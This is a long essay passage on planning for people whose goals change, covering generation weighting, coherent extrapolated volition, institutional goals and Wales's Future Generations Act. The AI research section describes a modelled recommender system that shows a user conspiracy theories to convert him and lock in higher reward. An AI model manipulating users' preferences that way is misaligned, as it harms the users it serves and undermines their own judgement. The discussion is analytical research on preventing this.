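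Weighting generations is also difficult, because equal weights favour reshaping people early, and the advantage grows with the length of the plan. In the trustees' case, Plan 2 beats Plan 1 if the present generation has less than three sevenths of the weight. If the present generation and each later one are weighted equally, Plan 2 scores 5.5 and loses with one later generation, but scores 7.25 and wins with three.

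In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone scores childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would score parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same three-to-one weights, adoption scores 38, and Pettigrew concludes that a government could legitimately nudge this person into adopting. Any later score for parenthood above 24 would have been enough, so a government that was good at making people enthusiastic about the results of its nudges could justify a great many of them.

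All four rules use only the scores, which are the same for the schools and the space camps. Education differs from propaganda in how it changes people. Mixed schools let children meet the people their parents despise and make up their own minds. The space camps would be easier to defend if they also taught the case against expansion, even if just as many children became enthusiasts.

### Changing goals in AI research

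AI researchers face the same problem, because systems that learn what users want can also influence what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by modifying a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step to collect rewards. In the modified version, the person's reward function can change at every step, partly because of what the system does.

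Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a believer who scores it at 100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so it will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that always uses Bob's initial scores won't show him the theories. But if Bob was already a believer when the system learned his scores, it will keep him a believer, and will convert him back if he loses interest. The researchers call this "reward lock-in".

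They compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged influence that seems objectionable or was too cautious to be practical. One that they devised resembles approval by both. It allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates that policy at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. They also found that they could make the influence in an example seem desirable by changing the story and keeping the numbers the same. The right objective may therefore depend on facts that the numbers don't include, as it does with the schools and the space camps.

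Later work takes more account of those facts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift over time. A developer needs to know whether these people have changed their minds or are just answering inconsistently. Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how AI systems influence preferences, instead of trying to satisfy the preferences people hold at one moment. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the concern to whole societies, whose values can drift slowly or shift abruptly when conditions change. It argues that developers assume fixed goals both when they adopt one set of values as a target and when they build assistants that follow each user's current preferences.

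These proposals address the right question about the space camps but so far leave it unresolved. Bob might endorse his beliefs on reflection once he has been converted, so someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation.

### People who exist because of the plan

In the cases so far, the planner could consult the goals of someone who already existed. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah is deciding when to conceive, so her child has no goals to consult yet. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. Obviously she should wait. But a child conceived in three months would be a different person, because it would come from a different egg and sperm. If forty good years are better than none, a child conceived now could not complain about her decision, because otherwise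 that child would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous.

Long-term plans affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so they can change who is born on a large scale. Suppose the residents of 2126 will have a welfare of 4 if the city spends the fund early, and a different set of residents will have a welfare of 7 if it saves the fund. If 4 is still a life worth living, spending early makes no one in 2126 worse off than they would otherwise have been, and it makes today's residents better off. Spending early therefore passes the Pareto test, even though it leaves the city permanently poorer.

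Asking whether Deborah would approve afterwards doesn't help, because she would love whichever child she had and be glad she had not done otherwise. Pettigrew argues that her later selves would be equally happy either way, so her present preference for a child without the disease should decide. The same reasoning supports saving the fund if today's residents care how well the people of 2126 live, whoever they turn out to be. In surveys, most people say they do. But if the residents didn't care, their goals would give the trustees no reason to save, while a utilitarian could still say that 7 is better than 4.

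The trustees can partly repair the goal model by giving rows to positions instead of individuals, such as "whoever lives on the flood plain in 2126". Whoever that is will be better off if the city saves. This helps less when the plans lead to different numbers of people, because the trustees must then decide whether more rows are better, which returns them to the dispute between population theories. Pettigrew faces a small version of this problem within a single life. His weights add up to 1, which he thinks is harmless when every possible life contains the same number of selves, but not when some contain more than others.

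### Speaking for people not yet born

*The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* points out that later generations can neither take part in an earlier generation's decisions nor hold it to account. Planners therefore need some substitute for asking later generations what they want.

The trustees could try to predict what people will want. If Inglehart is right that early conditions shape values, forecasts of how secure and prosperous children will be in 2090 give weak evidence about the goals of adults in 2126. But the forecast depends on the plan. If the trustees choose the space camps, they can correctly predict that the city will have many space enthusiasts, and then cite that prediction as a reason to choose the camps.

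Planning for goods that are useful for almost any goal, such as health, knowledge and money, requires much less forecasting. A trustee who doesn't know whether people in 2126 will care about moors or rockets can still be fairly sure that they won't want lead in their water. This approach doesn't settle what to do when useful goods compete. For example, the trustees could sell the moor and invest the proceeds. Money has more uses than a moor, but it can't bring back an extinct species.

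A representative can argue with the trustees when such conflicts arise, and some governments have created offices to do this. Unlike a lawyer, though, the representative will never hear from the people being represented. One representative could be sure that future people will want wild nature, and another that they will want expansion, and both could serve a full term without anyone being able to correct them.

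Future Design, an approach developed by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, asks ordinary people to speak for future generations. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested it in a game in which each group of three represented one generation and had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one. In some groups, one member spoke for future generations. According to Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*, 60 per cent of the groups with such a member chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

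A later study, *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, used a version of the game with individual players, in which the selfish option paid 3,600 points and the sustainable one 2,700. Taking the selfish option cut both of a future participant's possible payoffs by 900 points, to 2,700 and 1,800. If every selfish choice cut later payoffs by another 900, four selfish players in a row would earn 9,000 points in total, while four sustainable players would earn 10,800. With only two players, the selfish pair would earn more, so the case for sacrifice depends on how many people come afterwards.

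In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) also had people play alone. Some first imagined themselves as the next generation and said what they would want from the current one, then returned to their own role and chose. Kuo and colleagues report that this made them 15.8 per cent more likely to choose the sustainable option.

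Kuo and colleagues tested the idea on carbon taxes in a 2021 online survey in Taiwan, with 950 valid responses. They asked half of the participants to answer five open questions about the lives of future generations and to take on their role. Everyone then compared four carbon taxes with the country's existing scheme. The exercise raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 per cent. Nobody had to pay the tax they chose, so the effect might be smaller in a referendum. Their review also reports that imaginary future generations had a large effect in rural Bangladesh but little in its cities, and that in another study they did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

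These experiments are good evidence that taking on the role can make people give more weight to the future, but much weaker evidence that players know what future people will want. Players didn't need to work that out in the game, because future players obviously want more points.

### Leaving people able to change the plan

The obvious response to knowing so little is to let later people decide. Suppose the trustees own a moor, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the residents of 2126 will want it wild and a 40 per cent chance that they will want housing. The result is worth 10 if they get the use they want, 8 if they want housing but have to build it themselves, and 0 if they are left with the other use.

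| | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build on the moor now | 4 |
| Keep it wild under a covenant that nobody can lift | 6 |
| Keep it wild and let later residents decide | 9.2 |

Flexibility is worth 3.2 points more than the permanent covenant. But a greedy generation in 2060 could build on the moor without thinking of 2126, which would lower the expected value to 4. The covenant is better only if the chance of that happening is above about 62 per cent.

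The case for aiming at a waystation instead of one ideal society supports the same conclusion. MacAskill includes explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open.

Regular reviews do little good if the plan has shaped the reviewers. Carroll and colleagues note that asking Bob again every so often may not release him from lock-in, since once he is a believer he may ask to stay one. Under Plan 2, the committee that meets in 2090 to reconsider space expansion would consist of people who went to space camp, so the trustees would learn very little from even a unanimous vote to continue. A charter could reduce this problem by paying for advocates of the uses it rejected, or by leaving some districts out of the programme so that reviewers could compare them with the rest.

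Later people's freedom to change the plan can also discourage earlier ones from making sacrifices for it. Kuo and colleagues describe an analysis of discussions in the Future Design game, which found that some players were reluctant to choose the sustainable option because the next generation might not continue their good work. A donor who expects the mayor of 2060 to spend the fund on a party may not give anything. A generation that is free to change everything can also take that freedom from the next one, for instance by building on the moor. So the trustees need to limit each generation's choices a little to protect the freedom of those that follow. They could require two votes, ten years apart, before anyone builds on the moor, and only one vote to leave it alone.

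## What people would want after reflection

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) uses this case to distinguish Fred's decision, to take box A, from his "volition", to have box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked without really helping him.

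If the households gave expansion into space a 0 only because they think it is impossible, their score may be mistaken in the same way as Fred's request for box A. Idealisation would correct that score, and it lies somewhere between taking people's goals as they are and planning from an ethical theory. The trustees can say that the households are mistaken, as a theorist could, but they judge the mistake by what the households themselves care about.

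To base a charter on what people would want after reflection, the trustees have to believe that these corrected goals have more authority than people's actual ones, that correcting someone's goals gives a definite result, and that different people's corrected goals overlap enough to act on. These assumptions seem easy to accept in Fred's case because he lacks only one fact and nobody else wants the box.

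### From one missing fact to all of them

Many philosophers have held that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces these full-information theories to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two options is the one people prefer once they know both. The theories can discount a desire someone has, such as a woman's longing to marry her high-school sweetheart when she would be miserable with him. They can also count desires that a person would have only if he knew more. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, but it would still be good for him if he would love it.

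Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, while Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of the person would want for the uninformed one. Railton's theory explains why Hanna needs advice about her farm. A Hanna who knew everything about property prices wouldn't need a surveyor's report, but she would want the actual Hanna to get one.

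Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to everyone alive. He was looking for something to ask of an AI far more capable than people, and proposed that it should work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" and act on that. His definition has eight clauses:

1. If we knew more: Fred would ask for box B.
2. If we thought faster: someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought.
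3. If we were more the people we wished we were: Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. His volition therefore leaves out the murder.
4. If we had grown up farther together: the AI should model people influencing one another, because nobody develops their values alone in a padded cell.
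5. Where the results converge: if the future depends on choices that people have not made yet, the AI should leave those options open.
6. Where our wishes cohere: strength counts as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent.
7. Extrapolated as we wish: a desire counts only if the person would want it to count.
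8. Interpreted as we wish: the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want.

Yudkowsky also describes three ways the result for one person can be unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a resident would complain if the trustees built on the moor and also if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need years of education first, and at a long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible.

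How far planners extrapolate people's wishes matters a great deal if the planners are human. Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because we predict one another badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer should stand. By this standard, the trustees may correct the households' 0 if the households accept what the engineers tell them about space travel, but not on the grounds that wiser households would share the expansionists' excitement.

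### Stopping things and steering towards things

Yudkowsky's proposal requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

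Yudkowsky gives no thresholds, so suppose the city's charter sets some. The city carries out a use of the fund only if at least 80 per cent of residents would choose it first after reflection, and blocks any use that at least 25 per cent would strongly regret. Half the residents belong to the household group, 30 per cent are conservationists and 20 per cent are expansionists. Reflection leaves their rankings unchanged, and each group would strongly regret its lowest-scoring use.

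| | Would choose it first | Would strongly regret it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 50% | 30% | Blocked |
| Wild nature | 30% | 20% | Allowed, but not carried out |
| Expansion into space | 20% | 50% | Blocked |

The money stays in the bank. This is reasonable if waiting does little harm, since the trustees can ask again later. But if a developer is about to buy the moor, the conservationists in effect lose under the rule. A rule that makes action difficult favors whoever benefits from inaction, so the trustees would need to decide what counts as doing nothing before they could apply the rule fairly.

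Two days after he wrote the rule down, Yudkowsky had doubts about it too. He worried that a rule requiring broad agreement would be very hard to repeal, because repealing it would also require broad agreement. He therefore moved it from the core of the proposal to a list of arrangements that people might adopt later.

### Why correct people at all?

Someone who thinks trams are objectively better than car parks has an obvious reason to correct, or idealise, people's preferences, since better-informed people are more likely to be right. A subjectivist, who thinks things are good for people because they want them, can't give that reason. *Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) therefore asks what reason a subjectivist has to idealise.

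Enoch's example, as Sobel reports it, is a watch. Checking the batteries makes sense because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. But if the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a flat battery would be as right as any other. Likewise, if Hanna's desires make things good for her, it is hard to see what could be wrong with the desires she has. Enoch suspects that subjectivists idealise because their theory would otherwise give embarrassing answers, and that they are adjusting it to fit a truth they officially deny.

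Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't fully a desire for that thing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we would have her rinse her mouth between samples, make sure she was equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. The tester could take these precautions without knowing which flavour was which, so they don't assume that any particular flavour is the right answer. They make sure that she is responding to the ice cream rather than to hunger or a leftover taste. In larger choices, information about the options likewise makes sure that people are responding to the options themselves. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook: A Reply to Sobel's Reply* continued the dispute.

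Sobel's reply is convincing for Fred and for the households, but it supports only part of Yudkowsky's definition. The first clause covers accurate information about the options, but Fred might know exactly what killing Steve would be like and still want to do it. To rule out the murder, Yudkowsky needs the third clause, which changes Fred's character to fit his wish to be a man without hatred. That wish is just another of Fred's desires, and desires about desires aren't always better than the ones they are about. A man who grew up being told that homosexuality is a sin may wish that he did not love his partner. A planner who always followed such wishes would work against him because of what he was taught as a child.

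A simpler approach avoids some of these difficulties. The philosopher Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, counts only intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things people want for their own sake. Fred wants box A only as a means to the diamond, so a planner can ignore his request for the box without imagining an ideal Fred. The trustees could correct many mistakes about flood defences and interest rates in this way. But this approach doesn't show what people would come to want for its own sake after new experiences.

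### Many ideal selves

Even with perfect information, a person might not reach a definite answer. One problem, which Sobel raised in earlier work, is that some experiences prevent a person from having others. A person could not compare all her possible first kisses by trying them, because after one or two she could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never been kissed.

The order in which people learn things can also affect what they want. Suppose there are twenty equally sensible ways for Hanna to think through the future of her farm. In some she begins with her father's letters, and in others with a month in her grandchildren's cramped flats, but she learns the same facts in all of them. After nine of these processes she wants to keep the farm, after seven she wants to sell to her brother, and after four she wants to sell to the developer. The twenty Hannas all have the facts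 right, but they disagree about how much her promise to her dead father matters if keeping it would deny her grandchildren homes, and more facts about farming would not settle that.

She could try to pick the best way of reflecting. If she picks the one she favours now, her present opinions about how to reflect become the only opinions that reflection can't correct. If she picks the one she would favour after reflecting, she first has to know which way of reflecting to use. Her approval afterwards wouldn't show that she had picked the best one, as with Bob and his conspiracy theories.

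Yudkowsky's last two clauses are circular in this way, because they depend on how people would wish to be extrapolated and interpreted. He acknowledges that the programmers must supply a reasonable procedure to begin with, and that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results. This doesn't worry him much as long as each result is a good place to live. Someone would have to judge whether it is, though, and he is unsure whether to let anyone do so. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and either approve or stop it. But an American from 1800, shown the America of 2000, might have stopped it because of interracial marriage. Without a judge, people would be trusting their whole future to a procedure that nobody had seen work.

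Hanna's twenty ideal selves could vote. If each had one vote, the nine who want the farm would win, though a different voting rule might favour her brother's offer as a compromise. Hanna might reasonably wonder why she should accept the result, since selves who voted the same way could have had incompatible reasons. Alternatively, the actual Hanna could look over her ideal selves and decide which one to trust. She would by then be choosing among well-informed versions of herself, so this is less odd than it sounds, even though it seems to return the decision to the person whose ignorance was the reason for idealising. People do something similar when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the kind of person who succeeds in it.

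Some choice of this sort is probably unavoidable. If Hanna puts off her decision until she learns what her ideal self would want, her ideal self still has to decide about the promise. The ideal self knows everything, but she can't decide by asking what an ideal self would want.

Hanna can still learn a lot from her ideal selves if she treats them as advisers. All twenty reject the bad lease on her fields, so she has a strong reason to reject it too. The trustees could use imagined reflection in the same way, ruling out whatever people would reject under nearly every sensible version of it. They have less right than Hanna to choose among the remaining options, because they are choosing for other people.

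### Would different people come to agree?

Yudkowsky's proposal requires each person's wishes to be consistent with one another and with other people's. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, doesn't assume that people would agree about everything. After reflection, nearly everyone would still object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

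Arbital also points out that people can accept a procedure while they disagree about its result. If two physicists disagree about the electron's mass, neither would want an AI that assumed the other's figure or one in between, but both could accept an AI that worked out the mass from experiments. But the electron has a mass whatever the physicists think. If there is no such fact about what is worth wanting, a conservationist who accepts the procedure today has less reason to accept its result when it favours rockets.

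Giving weight to strong feelings creates a different risk. Arbital says that a small minority who care intensely about animals should be able to protect them, since few people would gain much from hurting animals in a rich future. But a small minority might also care intensely about hurting others. A note added in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with showing how much power such a minority could have under a bargaining method in which one random person decides for everyone if talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell worth −100 to the rest, and anyone else would create a future worth 1 to them. Leaving the decision to a random person is then worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, to the rest. They would do better to accept a future worth 0 to them, so the cruel 1 per cent could demand almost everything.

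In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how much agreement to expect. They ask whether most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes a future good and be motivated to bring it about. This is a demanding standard. Someone who wants to help the poor, but would not change course on learning that something else mattered more, doesn't meet it.

The best case for expecting such agreement is that many moral disputes rest on different beliefs about the facts, or on errors that people would admit once someone pointed them out. AI advisers could correct many of these mistakes, and might reason about ethics better than any philosopher has. Growing wealth could help too. Once people have nearly everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their spending. People who care about the distant future may also end up controlling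 more of it, because they save more.

Yudkowsky also replies to the objection that other people are too nasty. A critic who calls them nasty must have something nicer in mind, and that standard came from a human brain. If even nasty people can recognise an outcome as horrible, they already have a standard that reflection can build on. This shows that people can improve by their own standards, but not that everyone's standards are the same.

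Forethought argues that people's moral agreement today is weaker evidence than it looks that they would agree after reflection. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Most people have done very little moral reflection, so their agreement may only show that they haven't reflected enough to diverge. Some of it also comes from outside pressure. For example, the Mormon Church accepted polygamy until 1890, when it gave up the practice under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

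The argument that people will give more to others as they get richer also has a problem. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return. People can also have selfish or ideological goals that are never fully satisfied, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

People also do not necessarily want to follow their wiser selves. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after thousands of years of reflection you would see no justification for favouring your partner over a stranger. You would probably still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many people would see a very reflective version of themselves as an alien whose advice they would not want to take.

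Their main argument covers two possibilities about morality, one of which is moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. If realism is true, people who reflect well might come to share the same moral beliefs, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the truth to strike most of them as very strange. If moral beliefs motivate people automatically, those who like their lives as they are may avoid learning the truth. If moral beliefs don't, people may learn it and carry on as before, as many already do when they accept that they should give more to charity.

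If moral realism is false, there is no independent moral truth for people's views to converge on. Each person starts from her own attitudes and reflects using methods she finds persuasive, and both the attitudes and the methods differ from person to person. Two people might both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open questions "free parameters". If two people have to agree on twenty of these, and have an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, the chance that they agree on all twenty is only about 12 per cent.

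The anti-realist half of this argument is stronger. The realist half relies on a guess that the moral truth would seem alien to people, and even if it did, people have sometimes acted on moral conclusions that their grandparents would have thought absurd. The anti-realist half still depends on how much agreement a plan needs. If a future is nearly worthless unless it gets all twenty questions right, as "No easy eutopia" suggests, then 12 per cent is a problem, but trustees who only want to keep lead out of the water need agreement on just one question.

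Moorhouse and MacAskill think the future is most likely to go very well if some people come to aim at what is best and can trade with everyone else. After considering these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### Aspirations, or a theory after all?

*Position*, by Kazeev and Phan, argues for minimum standards for AI as a way of holding it to people's aspirations. An AI system should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The paper says that people want these things on reflection, even if they behave otherwise. For instance, users say that they value honesty in an AI but give higher ratings to systems that agree with them. In a European survey, 68 per cent said that bribery and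 connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Presumably few of them would choose to live in a country that worked like that.

So far this is a modest kind of idealisation. Most people would readily agree, once someone explained it, that they prefer a correct diagnosis to a flattering one. But Kazeev and Phan also say that the floor should hold even if humanity would reject part of it after reflection. They admit that a comforting lie can help people, as when exaggerated confidence in a treatment encourages patients to keep taking it. If an ideally informed humanity approved of such lies, an AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would tell them, whereas one that respected the floor would not.

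Their defence is that accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, and that one can check each of them against something other than public opinion. The first point works well for accuracy and competence, which even a thief needs. It works less well for honesty, because a swindler benefits from other people's honesty but would lose money by being honest himself. On the second point, a test can show whether a system is honest but not that it ought to be, since one could measure cruelty just as objectively.

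The trustees might face this choice if they could overstate the fund's future returns to stop residents from raiding it, and the residents, fully informed, would later be glad of the lie. The lie could be acceptable under idealisation, but the floor forbids it. Here the floor is a small piece of ethical theory, though many people would accept it without accepting the rest of any theory. It also leaves most of the trustees' problem unsolved, because Kazeev and Phan count growth versus conservation among the legitimate disagreements that the floor doesn't decide.

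## The goals of states, firms and other institutions

Over a hundred years, much of what happens to the city's fund will depend on institutions. A port authority controls the harbour, a land trust owns half the moor, and the council appoints the trustees. These bodies may outlive everyone who now works for them, and any of them could wreck a long-term plan. But the trustees can't survey a port authority as they would survey a resident. Its chief executive and its dockers may disagree about what it is for, and its founding statute may state a third purpose.

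### Charters, coalitions and group agents

The easiest way to identify an institution's goals is to read its charter. Suppose a port authority's charter requires it to promote trade and keep the harbour safe. The text is public and changes slowly, and a court may enforce it. However, readers can't tell from it what the authority will do when trade and safety conflict. Similarly, Boston and Philadelphia ran the funds Benjamin Franklin left them quite differently, although both worked from the same will.

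Richard Cyert and James March offered a more realistic model in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things and bargain over what the firm will do. Such a firm aims for targets that count as good enough, called aspiration levels, rather than maximising anything. It looks for a new way of doing things mainly when it misses a target.

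These targets change with experience. Suppose the port's managers aim to handle 100 ships a week but handle only 60, and each year they set the new target halfway between the old target and the latest result. After four years at 60 ships, the target has fallen to 62.5. The managers are then nearly content, so a planner who knew only the original target would be wrong to expect desperate measures from them.

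Cyert and March also thought that firms rarely settle the conflicts between their goals and instead attend to one goal at a time. The port might hire twenty safety inspectors after an accident and dismiss them three years later when profits fall, without anyone deciding how much profit to give up to prevent an accident. Spare money reduces conflict because each department can get most of what it wants. On this model, a forecaster should ask which target the port is missing and how much money it has to spare. For a long time, there was little evidence on how firms divide their attention. Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, noted that empirical studies had covered at most two goals, far fewer than a port has.

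Christian List and Philip Pettit go further in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that some groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and goals that they act on, and that a group's attitudes can differ from those of most of its members. This can happen even in a committee of three.

### When the majority contradicts itself

Three of the fund's trustees are considering a sea wall. They agree to build it if and only if two claims are both true:

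- P: the sea will flood the low streets this century.
- Q: a wall would keep the water out.

| | P | Q | P and Q (build the wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tomos | Yes | No | No |
| Priya | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee is consistent, but a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority rejects "P and Q", which is known as the discursive dilemma. The board can escape it by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows from them. It then builds the wall, although two of the three trustees think it shouldn't. Or it can vote only on the conclusion and refuse the wall, but then it has no agreed reason for refusing, because Priya doubts the flood and Tomos doubts the wall.

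Anyone predicting what the board will do needs to know which method it uses. If it votes on premises, polling the trustees about the wall gives the wrong forecast. A forecaster should instead ask them about each claim separately and read the minutes, since a board that has formally accepted P may feel bound by it in later decisions.

If the board votes on conclusions, the poll works, but the decision doesn't reliably predict the next one. Suppose the board next votes on whether to ban new houses on the low streets, which makes sense if P is true. An outsider might infer from the vote against the wall that the board doesn't expect a flood, and predict that it will allow the houses. But Megan and Tomos would vote for the ban.

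Voting on premises also gives members a reason to misreport their views. Tomos expects the flood, but he can stop the wall by voting against P. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether Tomos cares more about stopping the wall or about answering honestly.

A better voting rule won't fully solve this problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgements on connected claims like these if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats members equally and settles each claim by the same rule. (The result is related to Arrow's theorem about voting.) To be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, which is why List and Pettit attribute the view to the group. A sceptic can reply that only the trustees believe anything and that "the board's view" is shorthand for the output of a rule.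 Forecasters need to know the rule either way, so they don't have to settle this.

The best model depends on the institution. A court or a regulator has to publish reasons and follow precedents, so it will often behave like List and Pettit's group agent. A port authority with feuding departments and no duty to publish its reasons will probably behave more like Cyert and March's coalition.

### Should an institution's goals count?

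Suppose the port authority wants to build a terminal on the harbour mudflats, where the trustees would like a nature reserve. The trustees could treat the authority's goal as an end, so that fulfilling it would make the plan better in itself. Or they could treat it as a constraint, a fact about what a powerful body will do that the plan has to take into account.

The case for counting an institution's survival as an end in itself is weak. If the council abolished the authority and found every employee, customer and creditor an equally good position elsewhere, it is hard to see who would be left to compensate. List and Pettit themselves think that what is good for a group agent matters only through its effects on individuals. When members of a religious congregation care about its survival for its own sake, that is a goal of the members, and the trustees can record it in the members' rows.

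The authority's goal can change the plan by acting as a constraint, even if it has no moral weight. Suppose the residents value a reserve on the mudflats at 10 and a reserve further up the coast at 7. If the authority has a 60 per cent chance of blocking the mudflats reserve, and the residents would then get nothing, that plan has an expected value of only 4, so the trustees should choose the reserve up the coast.

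This does reward the authority for obstruction. But over a century, the trustees can try to change who has power. If the council could remove the authority's veto at a loss of 2 to the residents, the mudflats would be worth 8 and the trustees should go back to them. If the trustees had counted the terminal as an end, they would still have to give it some weight after the veto was gone.

Giving institutions a say of their own can also count people twice. Suppose 520 residents prefer spending the fund on consumption and 480 prefer wild nature, and 100 of the 480 belong to the land trust. If the trust gets a vote for each member on top of the members' own votes, wild nature wins by 580 to 520, even though most residents prefer consumption. Residents would soon form associations to gain extra votes. The trustees avoid this by giving the trust no votes and using what it knows as evidence. But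 they should check whom their survey missed. The trust may also represent dead donors to whom it made promises, or people outside the city who use the moor, and their interests could be overlooked if the trust has no vote.

An institution's targets are often poor evidence of what people want. *Full-Stack Alignment* traces how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" in a recommender system, daily active users for the company that runs it, and quarterly revenue in the market. In schools, political pressure can make every debate about test scores and leave out the aim of raising creative or well-rounded citizens. A planner who took either set of targets at face value would pursue engagement, revenue or test scores instead of what people want.

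### Survival and changes of purpose

Institutions also tend to acquire the goal of continuing to exist, because the people inside them depend on them for wages, status and friends. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio. Researchers showed in 1955 that a vaccine worked, and a few years later the charity switched to birth defects. This was probably a better use of its volunteers than disbanding them, but a forecaster who relied on the charity's founding purpose would have expected it to close. If the trustees set up a body to maintain a sea wall, they should expect it to argue that the wall is still needed. Franklin avoided some of this problem by giving his funds an end date.

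The Mormon Church gave up a practice much closer to its identity, plural marriage. Forethought describes it as a defining feature of the church, so anyone who had read the church's doctrine in 1880 would have expected it to last. In 1887 Congress dissolved the church's corporation and provided for the seizure of much of its property, and in May 1890 the Supreme Court upheld the law. That autumn the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, advised members to obey the marriage laws, a change he attributed to divine revelation.

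On Cyert and March's model, the church was missing its most urgent target, surviving with its temples intact, and sacrificed another goal to meet it. On List and Pettit's model, the church could also reverse itself without giving up its claim to authority, because it had an accepted procedure for revising its views, revelation through its president. Some leaders went on approving plural marriages in secret after the announcement, and the church issued a second declaration against them in 1904.

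This case suggests that the trustees should ask which goals a long-lived partner would give up to save the others, and who has the authority to announce the change. The government had shown only that it was stronger than the church, which doesn't mean that plural marriage had never mattered to the church.

### A law for future generations

The people in charge of public bodies will leave office long before 2126, which gives them a simpler reason to neglect that year. Wales has tried to correct this by law. In *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Welsh parliament (the Senedd), Minnis (2026) explains that the 2015 Act sets seven national goals, including a prosperous, a resilient and a more equal Wales. Fifty-five public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to the goals, act on those objectives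 and report every year. They must also take account of five "ways of working", such as preventing problems and involving the people affected.

A Future Generations Commissioner, who serves for seven years, advises these bodies, reviews their conduct and makes recommendations. The Act requires them to take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless they have a good reason not to. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, considers formal reviews "not a strong power" but the strongest he has, according to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026). Commissioners had used this power only twice by March 2026, though Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) records another review, Project Ynni. An economist told the committee that the office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

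More power might not have helped, because an office that represents future generations still depends on current politicians to keep it. Two academics told the committee that Israel's commissioner for future generations could delay legislation, and that Israel abolished the post after a single term.

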